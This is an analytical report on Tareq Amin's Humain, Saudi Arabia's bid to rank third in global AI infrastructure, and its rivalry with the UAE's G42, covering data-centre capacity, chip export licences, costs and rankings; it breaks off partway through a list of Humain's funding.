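# Tareq Amin on Saudi Arabia's place in global AI and its rivalry with the UAE's G42

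## Tareq Amin, Humain and G42

Tareq Amin is the chief executive of Humain, an artificial intelligence company that Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund launched in May 2025. Humain builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops Arabic-language AI models. Amin says Saudi Arabia will become the world's third-largest provider of AI, behind the United States and China. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates (UAE) also has large AI ambitions, which it pursues through an older company, G42 of Abu Dhabi. Both companies run mainly on American chips, which they can buy only on terms that the American government sets.

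### Amin's career

Amin, a Jordanian-American, worked in mobile telephone networks before moving to AI. He has a degree in electrical engineering and physics from Portland State University in Oregon, according to One Giant Leap's *Tareq Amin*, a speaker's biography. The Milken Institute, an American think tank, lists his earlier employers as the carrier T-Mobile, the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and the Indian mobile operator Reliance Jio, where he was senior vice-president for technology development and automation.

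Amin made his name at Rakuten, a Japanese internet group that was building a mobile network from scratch. He joined in 2018 as chief technology officer (Digital TV Europe, *Rakuten Mobile CEO Tareq Amin steps down*, 2023) and became chief executive of the carrier on 30 March 2022, in a reshuffle that Rakuten Mobile (2022) announced that February. The network was an early large test of "open RAN". A radio access network (RAN) consists of the antennas and base stations that connect phones to the rest of the system. Operators have usually bought it as a package from one vendor, but with open RAN they mix parts from several vendors and run much of the work as software on ordinary servers. In August 2021 Amin launched a sister company, Rakuten Symphony, to sell the approach to other operators.

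Amin's engineering at Rakuten was admired more than the business was. In Fierce Network's *Tareq Amin departs from Rakuten*, the analyst Leonard Lee credited him with bringing open RAN as far as it had come. But Rakuten Mobile had not earned a profit. In 2022 Amin predicted that it would break even in 2023, a forecast the company later seemed to back away from. Rakuten Symphony had one large contract, to build a fourth German network for the operator 1&1, and only a few other named customers. Humain is a different business with a much richer owner, so the comparison is loose, but Amin has run a capital-intensive network before, and its customers and profits came more slowly than its technology.

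Amin left Rakuten on 7 August 2023. That October he became chief executive of Aramco Digital, a subsidiary that the Saudi state oil company Aramco had launched in January, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin joins Aramco Digital as CEO*. He recalled in TM Forum's *Aramco Digital's Tareq Amin spells out platform service ambitions* that he first asked the recruiters what an oil and gas company had to do with digital business. Part of the answer was that Aramco already used supercomputers and AI in exploration and drilling. It also had a net income of $161.1 billion in 2022 and wanted revenue from outside oil. Amin's plan for Aramco Digital covered cloud services, connectivity, cybersecurity and data, and he spoke of building "the Middle East's only platform company".

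### Humain

Mohammed bin Salman, the Saudi crown prince and prime minister, announced Humain on 12 May 2025, the day before President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh. He chairs both the company and the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund of about $900 billion that founded it. The fund's American publicists made use of the timing by sending the news to a contact who was preparing for Trump's trip (OMalia, 2025, *Saudi Arabia's PIF launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*).

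Humain started with existing businesses. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* describes a merger that took in Aramco Digital and the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence, which PIF had created in 2021. PIF has confirmed that it transferred the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence. It is less clear how much of Aramco Digital moved in 2025, because that October PIF and Aramco were still describing Aramco's AI assets as something the oil company "would contribute". Amin, who had been running Aramco Digital, moved at the start and became Humain's first chief executive.

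The company divides its work into four layers, each resting on the one below:

- **Data centres**, meaning the buildings with their power supply and cooling.
- **Cloud and computing infrastructure**, the chips and servers inside those buildings, which customers rent.
- **Models**, chiefly ALLaM, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) built for Arabic.
- **Applications**, such as the chatbot Humain Chat and Humain One, a software platform for managing office work.

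Each layer had its own president in Humain's first management team, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi Arabia creates future AI powerhouse called Humain*, which got the list from Humain's own AI assistant. The lower two layers need most of the capital. They also most directly affect the third-place goal, because a company can rent out a lot of compute (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models) without having a leading model of its own.

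PIF owned all of Humain at first. In October 2025, PIF signed a non-binding term sheet with Aramco for the oil company to take a "significant minority stake" (Wamda, *PIF, Aramco join forces through HUMAIN to accelerate Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions*, 2025). They completed the deal on 1 November 2026, and Aramco now holds 49% and PIF 51%. Aramco is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, together with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The cash goes to Humain for construction rather than to PIF. These figures are not enough to value the whole company, because the partners put no public price on the assets that Aramco is adding.

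The Saudi state is also Aramco's majority owner, so the purchase widened Humain's funding but left the company under state control. Private money is supposed to come next. Hancock (2026) reported in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* that Amin wants to list the shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, an adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that PIF has been explicit about wanting its companies to rely less on state money. Davis also thought a 2029 listing would be awkward because Humain would be seeking public investors in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still ahead.

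### G42

G42 began in Abu Dhabi in 2018, seven years before Humain. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. He also chairs MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that invests in AI. Senior members of ruling families chair both G42 and Humain, and each company's plans are hard to separate from its state's.

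Peng Xiao, G42's group chief executive, spent a decade in enterprise software and was chief technology officer of the American firm MicroStrategy, according to G42's *Find out more about us, our people, and our vision of AI*. Minority staff of the Senate Banking Committee have written that he gave up American citizenship and once ran a social media app that US intelligence agencies identified as an Emirati spying tool. They made these claims in a partisan document about the Trump family's business ties to Sheikh Tahnoon, but American officials were concerned about G42 before that dispute.

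G42 is a group of companies, whereas Humain is one operating company with four layers. Khazna runs data centres and has over 70% of its market, according to G42's *Our Companies*. Core42 provides cloud services and sovereign AI, which a country can run under its own control. Inception develops AI products. The rest serve particular fields. Presight does data analytics for large clients, M42 works in healthcare, Space42 in satellites and CPX in cybersecurity. AIQ, a joint venture between Presight and the Abu Dhabi oil company ADNOC, sells AI to the energy industry.

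G42 also took in foreign shareholders early. Its investors include Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Dalio Family Office. The most important is Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, and took a board seat, held by its president, Brad Smith. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* says that Microsoft also gained the right to audit how G42 used the technology, and that the company said the deal rested on a binding agreement with the US and UAE governments. The $15.2 billion figure in Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting* is Microsoft's wider spending in the UAE, not the price of its shares in G42.

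### Megawatts and export licences

Companies usually state the size of an AI data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW), which are units of electrical power. They do this because AI chips use so much electricity that the power supply limits how many a site can hold, and because a builder has to secure that supply years ahead, often before choosing the chips.

The Next Platform's *Saudi Arabia Has The Wealth* calculates how much power Nvidia's Blackwell chips need. A block of 576 chips, with its servers, storage and networking, draws about 1.16 MW, or roughly two kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 250,000 chips need about 500 MW, and a 1 GW cluster would hold around half a million.

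Power is an imperfect measure of computing capacity. Newer chips do more work per watt, so two sites with equal power can differ considerably in how much computing they do. Some builders quote only the power that reaches the computers, while others quote the whole site's draw, including cooling. A data centre can also have its power connected long before its chips are installed.

American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of the leading AI chips, and US export rules apply to those chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them. For many destinations, the seller needs an export licence, which is government permission to ship controlled goods to a particular buyer. The Biden administration had restricted sales to the Gulf, partly to stop chips from reaching China through third countries. A Saudi or Emirati company can therefore have the land, electricity and money for a data centre but be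 unable to get the chips for it.

The American government also has reasons to agree. Goldman (2025) reports in *Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future* that American AI companies want Gulf capital, and that officials would rather see the kingdom build on American technology than on Chinese. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Goldman that some partnerships with Gulf states made sense. But she worried about unrestricted access, because states with so much energy and capital might one day no longer need the United States. She thought Washington had strong leverage and could give it up for short-term trade deals.

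### Stargate UAE

The largest project that depends on this permission is in Abu Dhabi. On 22 May 2025, G42 and five partners announced Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster inside a planned 5 GW UAE–US AI Campus covering ten square miles. According to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, G42 builds the cluster, while OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the software company Oracle operate it. Nvidia supplies its GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. The Japanese investor SoftBank is also a partner, with no stated role. The partners expected the first 200 MW to start operating in 2026 and planned to power the campus with nuclear, solar and gas.

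They named no price for the Abu Dhabi project. The $500 billion cited in some news reports is the figure for the original Stargate, OpenAI's plan for data centres in the United States. The two are easy to confuse because OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank are in both, and Sheikh Tahnoon's MGX is a large backer of the American project. TNW puts the Abu Dhabi site at $30 billion. That figure comes from a single press report, but it is consistent with hardware costs. The Next Platform put 500 MW of Nvidia equipment at about $14 billion, which implies about $28 billion for a gigawatt, before land and buildings. At that rate, equipment for the full 5 GW campus would cost about $140 billion, well short of $500 billion.

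### The May 2025 visit

Both countries' projects became public within two weeks, around Trump's tour of the Gulf. He opened the tour on 13 May at an investment forum in Riyadh, with Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman, AMD's Lisa Su and Elon Musk. Humain, launched the day before, announced agreements with both chipmakers. With Nvidia it planned up to 500 MW of data centres over five years, holding several hundred thousand chips. The first delivery was to be 18,000 chips, or about 36 MW at two kilowatts each. With AMD it planned another 500 MW, spread between Saudi Arabia and the United States, at a cost of up to $10 billion. The statements were so vague that The Next Platform at first suspected the two companies were describing the same 500 MW.

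Trump went on to Abu Dhabi, where he and Emirati officials unveiled the campus that would house Stargate UAE. Booth (2025), in *G42*, called it the largest AI infrastructure project outside the United States. Under an accompanying agreement between the two governments, Emirati companies would also invest more in American data centres. The important commercial difference between the Saudi and Emirati announcements was that Humain's main partners that week were companies with chips to sell, whereas G42 had OpenAI, which needs enormous numbers of chips to run its products.

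During the tour Trump also promised Humain and G42 easier access to advanced chips, but by late October 2025 his administration had still not publicly approved the Nvidia exports to Humain, according to Semafor's *Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN sharpens AI playbook* (2025). The Saudi side of the bargain was also uncertain. The crown prince had promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, and Trump was asking for $1 trillion. In Trump's first term, the kingdom had promised $450 billion and spent about $92 billion, by The Next Platform's count.

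## What Amin means by third place

Amin has placed Saudi Arabia third in AI since the summer of 2025, but what is being ranked has changed several times, both in his own statements and in reporters' paraphrases of them.

### The record

Humain's first public target was to handle 7% of global AI model training by 2030, according to Arab News' *PIF's HUMAIN to launch $10bn AI fund in global tech push* (2025), which was published after Amin spoke to the Financial Times in May 2025. Amin put the cost of the whole project at $77 billion. He said he was in a hurry because whoever finished first would "secure a good chunk of the market share".

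Amin stated the third-place goal most plainly in August, when he told CNBC that Humain wanted only the United States and China to rank above it as providers of AI. Newsio's *Saudi AI firm Humain is pouring billions into data* reproduces the interview.

Amin soon made a narrower claim on *All-In*, an American podcast hosted by technology investors. He said Saudi Arabia had "a good shot to be the third largest country in infrastructure", according to the machine transcript in Speak AI's *Inside Saudi Arabia's AI Ambition*. He described Humain Chat as already launched and Humain One as due in October, which dates the interview to between late August and October 2025.

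On 28 October 2025 Amin spoke in Riyadh at the Future Investment Initiative (FII), the kingdom's annual investment conference. Semafor and Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* (2025) both reported the goal as third place in AI infrastructure. Alrajjal's CNN article, *Saudi Arabia is making a massive bet*, described the goal as becoming the third-largest AI market. These are the reporters' phrases, and Dawn quotes Amin himself saying something vaguer, "Our ambition is really, really massive."

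Three weeks later, at a US-Saudi forum in Washington, Amin called the plan "an ambitious, crazy thing" (Fortune, 2025). That week, Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, quantified third place as 6% of the world's AI computing power by 2034. Kahn attributes the figure to Humain and does not quote Amin.

In February 2026, at PIF's Private Sector Forum, Amin said Saudi Arabia had what it needed to become the "world's largest AI token exporter" (Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world's largest AI token exporter* (2026)). Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and produces, and AI companies usually charge by the token. Amin had previously spoken of third place rather than first, and of computing capacity rather than exports. The older ranking also appears in an undated interview, Oxford Business Group's *Tareq Amin, CEO,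 HUMAIN*, where he says the kingdom can become "the world's third major centre for AI compute".

At LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh, on 31 August 2026, Amin talked more about what Humain had built. He described "a country rallied around a mission" (Al Majalla's *LEAP 2026*, 2026) and said in a statement about a new customer, the software company Adobe, that infrastructure was "only the starting point" (TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin's Humain flexes its AI muscle*). A week later, *The 'Switzerland' of AI*, an interview by Martin (2026) for Semafor, described the project as a bet that Saudi Arabia could join the two leaders as "a global AI superpower", though Amin's own answers in it are more modest.

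### What would have to be measured

The CNBC version compares a company with two countries. It makes little sense as a ranking of companies, since the United States alone has several cloud providers far larger than Humain. A ranking of countries is coherent, but it would count every AI data centre on Saudi soil, including those that Amazon and Microsoft own, and exclude anything Humain builds abroad. Saudi Arabia could therefore reach third place even if Humain accounted for only a modest part of the total.

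| Version of the goal | What to count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Third-largest AI provider | Worldwide sales or use of a country's AI services, including its models | Sales of computing power and sales of models are hard to add together |
| Third in AI infrastructure | Working AI chips in each country, adjusted for their speed | Companies publish megawatts more often than chip counts |
| Third-largest AI market | Spending on AI by customers inside each country | Leaves out exports, which are central to Amin's plan |
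| 6% of world AI computing power by 2034 | Saudi computing power and the world total | The world total in 2034 is a guess |
| Largest token exporter | Tokens produced in each country for customers abroad | No customs office counts them, and a token from a small model is worth less than one from a leading model |

"Market" is the least believable of these. The CNBC article puts the Saudi data-centre market at $1.33 billion in 2024, rising to $3.9 billion by 2030, compared with more than $200 billion in the United States.

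Whether Humain reaches the 6% target depends on how much everyone else builds. Humain plans about 6 GW by 2034, so 6% implies a world total of about 100 GW. If the world builds 200 GW, the same Saudi data centres would amount to 3%. A 6% share also wouldn't guarantee third place, because another country could have more. The campus planned in Abu Dhabi alone is 5 GW.

The export goal is harder to judge. On *All-In*, Amin said that Humain ran about 19,000 chips from the American start-up Groq, that people in 130 countries used them, and that only 5% of the traffic came from Saudi Arabia. Semafor reported in August 2025 that about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in the kingdom. Both figures suggest that Humain exports nearly all of this service's output, but the total is small. To be the largest exporter, Saudi Arabia would have to pass the United States, whose companies already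 answer requests from all over the world. It is also unclear who the exporter is when a foreign company rents a Saudi data centre. If Elon Musk's xAI runs its models in one, the tokens come from Saudi Arabia, but xAI sells them and Humain collects rent.

The goal is therefore best read as third place in infrastructure. This reading is close to what Amin said on *All-In* and told Oxford Business Group, and outsiders can at least partly check it. Saudi Arabia is starting from a low base, with official data cited by Hancock showing 467 MW of data centres of every kind in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021.

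### The argument from energy

Amin's case begins with energy, which he told Oxford Business Group is the biggest constraint on AI infrastructure worldwide. On *All-In*, he added that demand for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) was only beginning to grow. If AI companies lack electricity, a country with spare electricity has something to sell them.

His next point is speed. At FII he told CNN that the Saudi grid is good enough that Humain does not have to build its own substations, which saves 18 months. In February 2026, at a Cisco AI summit, he said that more than 15 GW was available. Fierce Network's *Humain plugs in to 'remarkable,' plentiful power for AI advantage* reports his account that 16 government bodies took less than six weeks to identify 211 plots of public land with access to more than 14 GW.

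Available power still has to be contracted. In August 2025 Humain had secured electricity for one 100 MW data centre and was still negotiating the rest, according to Semafor. By September 2026 Amin was telling Martin that he wasn't worried about land or grid capacity and was pacing construction to match customers' commitments.

Land matters because Amin wants to build in standard units. He described to Oxford Business Group a system of prefabricated 100 MW blocks that crews assemble on site. Humain would sign up customers first and then add blocks as needed.

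Amin also claims an advantage on price. At the Cisco summit he said that Saudi power lowers the total cost of ownership, the cost of building and running a data centre over its life, by 20–30%. Electricity alone is unlikely to save that much once the chips are included. A site drawing 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At an assumed 8 cents each, that costs about $700 million a year, or $3.5 billion over five years. Amin puts the industry's construction cost at $11–12 million per megawatt, and The Next Platform estimates that Nvidia equipment adds about $28 billion per gigawatt. Power is then about 8% of the five-year bill, so even free electricity would save far less than 20%.

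The claim is more plausible for a tenant that brings its own chips and compares only the building and the power. On the same assumptions, electricity is about 23% of that smaller bill, and its share rises with a longer lease. Kahn reports a similar Saudi estimate, 30% below American costs for serving AI software, and attributes it to easy permitting and construction as well as energy. The 18 months may be worth more to customers than cheap power, since AI chips lose value quickly and a company short of compute is worse off for every month it waits.

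Amin said on *All-In* that Humain pays the same tariff that Google or Amazon would. That helps the case for Saudi Arabia as a location but weakens the case for Humain, because any competitor that builds there gets the same price.

Inference can run far from the user if the delay is short, and Amin says fibre-optic cables from Saudi Arabia can serve 4.4 billion people quickly enough. Customers also need legal assurance about their data. For this, he points to "data embassies", under which a data centre in Saudi Arabia would follow the law of the client's home country.

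Amin said on *All-In* that Saudi Arabia, which now leads in energy exports through oil, should look for a way to lead "through energy exports via tokens". Electricity is expensive to send across continents, but the answers a model produces can be sent cheaply by cable. This would not be a complete break with oil, since, as Amin told the Cisco summit, only 20% of the kingdom's energy is renewable.

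### What the UAE could also say

Most of this argument applies equally well to the UAE, which has cheap energy, rich state funds and a government that can approve projects quickly. Abu Dhabi is about 800 kilometres from Riyadh, which adds roughly four milliseconds through fibre, so it can reach much the same 4.4 billion people. Kahn notes that the UAE also wants to be a "third pole" of AI.

Saudi Arabia has a stronger claim on quantity. It is far larger than the UAE, and if the grid connections at the 211 plots are as ready as Amin says, it could add capacity at many sites at once. It also has more unmet demand at home. Hancock cites an Alvarez & Marsal estimate that Saudi Arabia has 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person, against about 50 in the UAE. Unmet demand is a reason to expect growth, but it is not an advantage in exporting. With some 11 million people, the UAE would also have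 about 550 MW in total, more than Saudi Arabia.

When CNN asked Amin whether the region had room for both countries, he welcomed the Emirati effort and said Humain was different because it was an operating company rather than a holding company. He did not claim better land or cheaper power than the UAE.

Amin's argument leaves out the risk of attack, which both countries share. In March 2026 drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and another strike damaged one in Bahrain. Hancock reports that Amazon had to move work to other regions and expected a long recovery. A customer choosing between the Gulf and a more expensive site elsewhere now has to weigh that risk against the savings.

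### Allam and the frontier

"Provider" suggests models as well as buildings, and Amin has become more cautious about models. In late 2025 he said that ALLaM 34B, the 34-billion-parameter version of Humain's Arabic model, "shifts the balance of where innovation comes from" (Fast Company Middle East's *Tareq Amin is building HUMAIN*). Even then, he said on *All-In* that Humain had built the model from scratch to learn how, with a team that included 40 scientists with doctorates, and that he was not trying to show it was better than OpenAI. At the PIF forum in February 2026 he again spoke of wanting his scientists to learn how hard such work is, though Zawya reported that they were building "proprietary frontier models", meaning models among the most capable in the world at the time.

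In September 2026 Amin told Martin that he did not think anybody in the Middle East could yet say they had "built a state-of-the-art frontier model". He said Humain had used about 4,000 chips to create Allam, while OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. This compares the chips used for one model with a company's whole stock, but the gap is so wide that the difference hardly matters. He also cited a shortage of experienced researchers, which buying more chips would not fix. CNBC had reported a year earlier that half of the AI-related jobs in Saudi Arabia were vacant.

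His short-term answer is open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them on their own machines. At LEAP, Humain released an Arabic open-weight model called HUMAIN M3. According to a Bloomberg report that Martin cites, Humain has built an AI platform on a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. That model is also called M3, so the Arabic model may be an adaptation of it.

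On 11 November 2026, Humain announced that an open-weight model with 3 trillion parameters would be available in the kingdom in December, and that it would own its "entire stack" (Alhamawi, 2026, *HUMAIN CEO unveils December AI stack rollout, HUMAIN+ launch plans for 2027*). Running such a model would give Saudi users a powerful system under local control, but it would not by itself show that Humain can train one.

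### A race between two countries

Martin Makaryan, a policy analyst at Johns Hopkins University, raised the main objection to the goal in the week Humain launched. He told Goldman that the real race is between the United States and China, that Riyadh understands it cannot become a global AI superpower, and that it can realistically seek leadership in the Middle East.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to Amin's claim about infrastructure, which concedes the first two places and does not require a leading model. His remarks about Allam even support Makaryan's view of the frontier. But third place could still be far behind second, and it would depend on American export licences. The objection applies more to the goal of becoming the largest exporter of tokens, since that would require outselling both leaders.

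## Humain and G42 compared

To be third in AI, behind the United States and China, Saudi Arabia has to outrank the UAE, which is also building AI data centres for foreign customers and buys chips from the same American companies.

When CNN raised the rivalry in October 2025, Amin said that knowledge of AI should not be "all centralized in one location" and that "it's good what is happening in the UAE", according to Alrajjal. When a host on *All-In* brought up the competition among Doha, Dubai, Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Bahrain, Amin talked about Saudi scientists who had come home from foreign universities. When he returned to the question, he did not mention the UAE but said he had learned innovation in the United States, scale in India and precision in Japan, and was learning "optimism and vision" in Saudi Arabia, according to Speak AI's transcript.

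Peng Xiao of G42 is blunter. "I don't see this as competition at all," he told Bloomberg Television. Reddy (2026) reported his remarks on 22 January in *UAE a global leader in artificial intelligence, says G42 CEO*. Xiao was glad that the whole region had taken up AI, but credited Abu Dhabi with starting it.

Both men may be sincere, because both think the world is short of computing power for inference. If they are right, Humain and G42 can each sell everything they build. But only one contender can rank third, however strong demand is, and the companies also need the same scarce chips and staff. Their sales pitches are nearly identical. Xiao says Abu Dhabi can serve almost four billion people quickly, from Singapore to Milan, and in October 2026 he presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

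Outside analysts do see a contest. In *Saudi chases AI ambitions with homegrown firm pitched to global investors* (Alsaar and El-Tabei, 2025), Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security said that the kingdom is short of AI talent and is competing with both the UAE and richer American firms. Robert Mogielnicki of the Arab Gulf States Institute thought the UAE's fast pace put more pressure on new Saudi companies to show that their plans were real, which is a reason to check Humain's announcements against what it has built.

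### Operating company or holding company

Amin also told CNN that Humain is "not a holding company" but an operating one. This fairly describes how the two are organised, since G42 is a group of separate businesses, but it is less convincing as a description of their work. G42 also runs data centres, through Khazna, and in January Xiao said that more than 7,000 construction workers were on the Abu Dhabi site around the clock.

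Humain is becoming a large investor. In January 2026 it paid $3 billion for about 1.2% of Elon Musk's xAI, according to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026). SpaceX bought xAI the following month. Martin calls Humain's purchase an early win because it came before SpaceX listed its shares. Amin also plans a global venture capital fund of $10 billion or more, which could open by the end of 2026, and a second investment vehicle, Humain Limitless, for AI companies in Saudi Arabia.

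"We don't do passive investments," Amin said, according to Hancock. Humain will back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. xAI fits that rule because it plans 500 MW of capacity with Humain. The investments are therefore partly a way to find customers, which supports Amin's claim that Humain is more than a holding company. They also make demand harder to judge, because some of Humain's customers will be companies it has invested in.

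### What each company has built

| Stage | Humain | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Running | Nvidia B300 and AMD MI355X clusters of unstated size (LEAP, 2026) | Khazna's existing data centres; Stargate UAE at 0 MW (November 2026) |
| Under construction | First 100 MW at Oxagon (September 2026) | First 200 MW of Stargate UAE (November 2026) |
| Contracted or agreed | 250 MW awarded to a builder (August 2026); up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems (October 2026); preliminary deal for up to 50 MW at Oxagon (October 2026) | The other 800 MW of Stargate UAE (May 2025) |
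| Announced only | xAI, 500 MW (2025); AMD and Cisco, 1 GW by 2030 (2025); Saudi Telecom, up to 1 GW (January 2026) | The other 4 GW of the campus (May 2025) |

The entries in Humain's column may overlap. AMD supplies chips, xAI would be a tenant and Saudi Telecom is a joint-venture partner, so two of the entries could refer to the same building.

At LEAP, Humain launched a cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips, with Saudi government bodies and companies already using it. It also said its AMD cluster was serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad. TelecomTV gives no megawatt figure for the service or the cluster. In its deal with Humain from the same week, Adobe is moving only its regional data-captioning work, which will run on Qualcomm chips.

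Humain has much more on order. It and the developer DataVolt have started on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon, the industrial zone of Neom, the new city that Saudi Arabia is building on the Red Sea (MEED, *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work*, 2026). In August Humain enlarged an order with the Saudi contractor Al-Moammar from 50 MW to 250 MW, to be built in phases (Asharq Al-Awsat, *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW*, 2026). In October it sought bids for another 100 MW in Riyadh, with an option to double the size. If none of these overlap, Humain has about 450 MW being built, awarded or out to tender. An Egyptian-Indian joint venture has also won a contract for a data centre in Riyadh (MEED, *Joint venture wins Riyadh data centre construction deal*, 2026).

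Amin told Martin in September that "my entire capacity is sold before it's deployed". At Oxagon, construction began before Humain had announced a customer. The first, the Dutch cloud company Nebius, came on 22 October with a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) puts the project at 360 MW, opening in phases from the end of 2027, so Nebius would take at most a seventh of it. Humain still has a year to sell the rest, so Amin's remark could turn out to be true, but for now it describes the capacity already in use better than the capacity still to come.

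Humain announced its 84 MW Nvidia expansion the same day. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the expansion covers about 27,000 chips, with the first due in the last quarter of 2026 and a newer generation in 2027, and that no contract value has been published. An American customer will take 50 MW, though Humain has not named the customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The expansion is about a sixth of the 500 MW that Humain and Nvidia announced in May 2025.

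G42 has a bigger single project than Humain and a much bigger customer, OpenAI, but its new campus may not be running yet. The research group Epoch AI estimates the progress of large data centres from satellite images, company statements and chip supplies. On 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* put the site's capacity at zero and projected 200 MW for December. Epoch's latest satellite image was a year old by then, so the zero is based on an estimated schedule rather than a recent look at the site.

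The date for the first 200 MW has slipped at least once. In January Xiao expected it within a couple of months, followed by 200–500 MW every quarter. By September Khazna was giving the fourth quarter as the date. That is still within the partners' original schedule, which was only for 2026, with no month or quarter. Epoch expects the full 1 GW in January 2028, which works out to about 185 MW a quarter after the first stage, slightly below Xiao's range. The first stage at Abu Dhabi is still twice the size of the one at Oxagon and should open about a year earlier.

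### Humain's targets

Humain's published targets don't quite match. Hancock gives 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. In the same week of September 2026, Amin told Martin that Humain had declared a build "towards 3 gigawatts". Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gives 2030 as the date for that figure.

Humain may have raised its 2030 goal while reporters kept using the old one. The two figures could also measure different things. Hancock's is for "AI computing capacity" and Arab News' is for data-centre capacity, which may include the power for cooling. If so, the data centres would draw 1.6 times as much power as their computers. Alexander gives an average ratio of 1.8 for the Gulf, where cooling takes more electricity than in most places. This explanation is therefore possible, but Humain has published nothing that confirms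 it.

The 2034 goal is roughly the 6.6 GW target that Saudi Arabia announced during Trump's visit. In September Humain chose a contractor for the basic infrastructure of a 6 GW campus under an early contractor involvement arrangement (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). In such arrangements, the contractor usually joins before the design is finished and the parties agree on a final price.

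To meet any of these targets, Saudi Arabia would have to build much faster than it has so far. By official figures, its total data-centre capacity grew by about 100 MW a year between 2021 and early 2026. Humain alone would have to add roughly 700 MW a year to reach 3 GW by the end of 2030.

### Saudi Arabia and the UAE in the world ranking

Analysts often convert AI chips into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, an older model, so that they can add different kinds together. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by Epoch AI that more than 60 of the largest AI data centres, some still under construction, total about 12 million H100 equivalents. That is about 27% of the compute installed worldwide, which implies a world total of about 44 million.

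Epoch expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or 0.6% of that total. If all 467 MW of Saudi Arabia's capacity held equally good chips, the kingdom would have the equivalent of about 590,000 H100s, or 1.3%. The true share must be much lower, since Gulf data centres were still mostly doing ordinary cloud work at the end of 2024. At that time, according to Alexander, Saudi Arabia and the UAE each had about 400 MW installed or under construction.

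Meeting Humain's goal of 6% of world compute today would take about 2.1 GW of the best current chips, and by 2034 it will take far more. Third place might require less, however, perhaps only a few percent. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States had about three quarters of the world's AI compute at the start of 2026, which leaves about a quarter for China and every other country.

*The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking by TRG Datacenters, which sells data-centre space, puts Saudi Arabia third, with 7.2 million H100 equivalents and 2.4 GW. It puts the UAE second, with 23.1 million and 6.4 GW, and China seventh. The Gulf totals far exceed anything then running, so they must consist mostly of planned capacity. China's figure of 289 MW across 230 clusters is too low to believe, given that three of the world's 60 or so largest AI data centres are there. If China were moved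 back into the top two, Saudi Arabia would be fourth, behind the UAE.

The UAE also does well on speed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, modelled how attractive countries are for data centres and put the United States and the UAE at the top, largely because big projects move fastest there. It found that the time a site takes to get power matters more than energy prices or tax breaks. A year's delay costs a typical 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, which supports Amin's argument that saving 18 months is worth a lot to a customer.

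### Paying for 3 GW

At Amin's figure of $11–12 million per megawatt, 3,000 MW would cost $33–36 billion. He wants shareholders to provide 30% of Humain's capital and outsiders 70%, which would mean about $10–11 billion from shareholders and $23–25 billion from lenders and other investors.

His price almost certainly leaves out the chips. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the construction contract for that data centre at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. Epoch's estimate for the 1 GW Stargate UAE, which includes the chips, is $37.9 billion. At that rate, 3 GW would cost about $114 billion, and the shareholders' 30% would be about $34 billion.

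Humain won't have to pay all of that. When it builds a data centre to order for a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies), the customer buys the chips. Humain has to buy the chips for its own cloud and inference services, and part of its latest state financing is to pay for them. Its bill will be between the two totals, depending on how much of the 3 GW it rents out as buildings and how much as working computers.

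Amin's May 2025 estimate of $77 billion for the whole project probably also leaves out the cost of chips. Spread over 6.6 GW, it comes to $11.7 million per megawatt, which is his price for a data centre without chips.

The money that Humain has announced so far is a modest part of even the lower total:

- **Aramco** is putting in $2.6 billion of cash during 2026.
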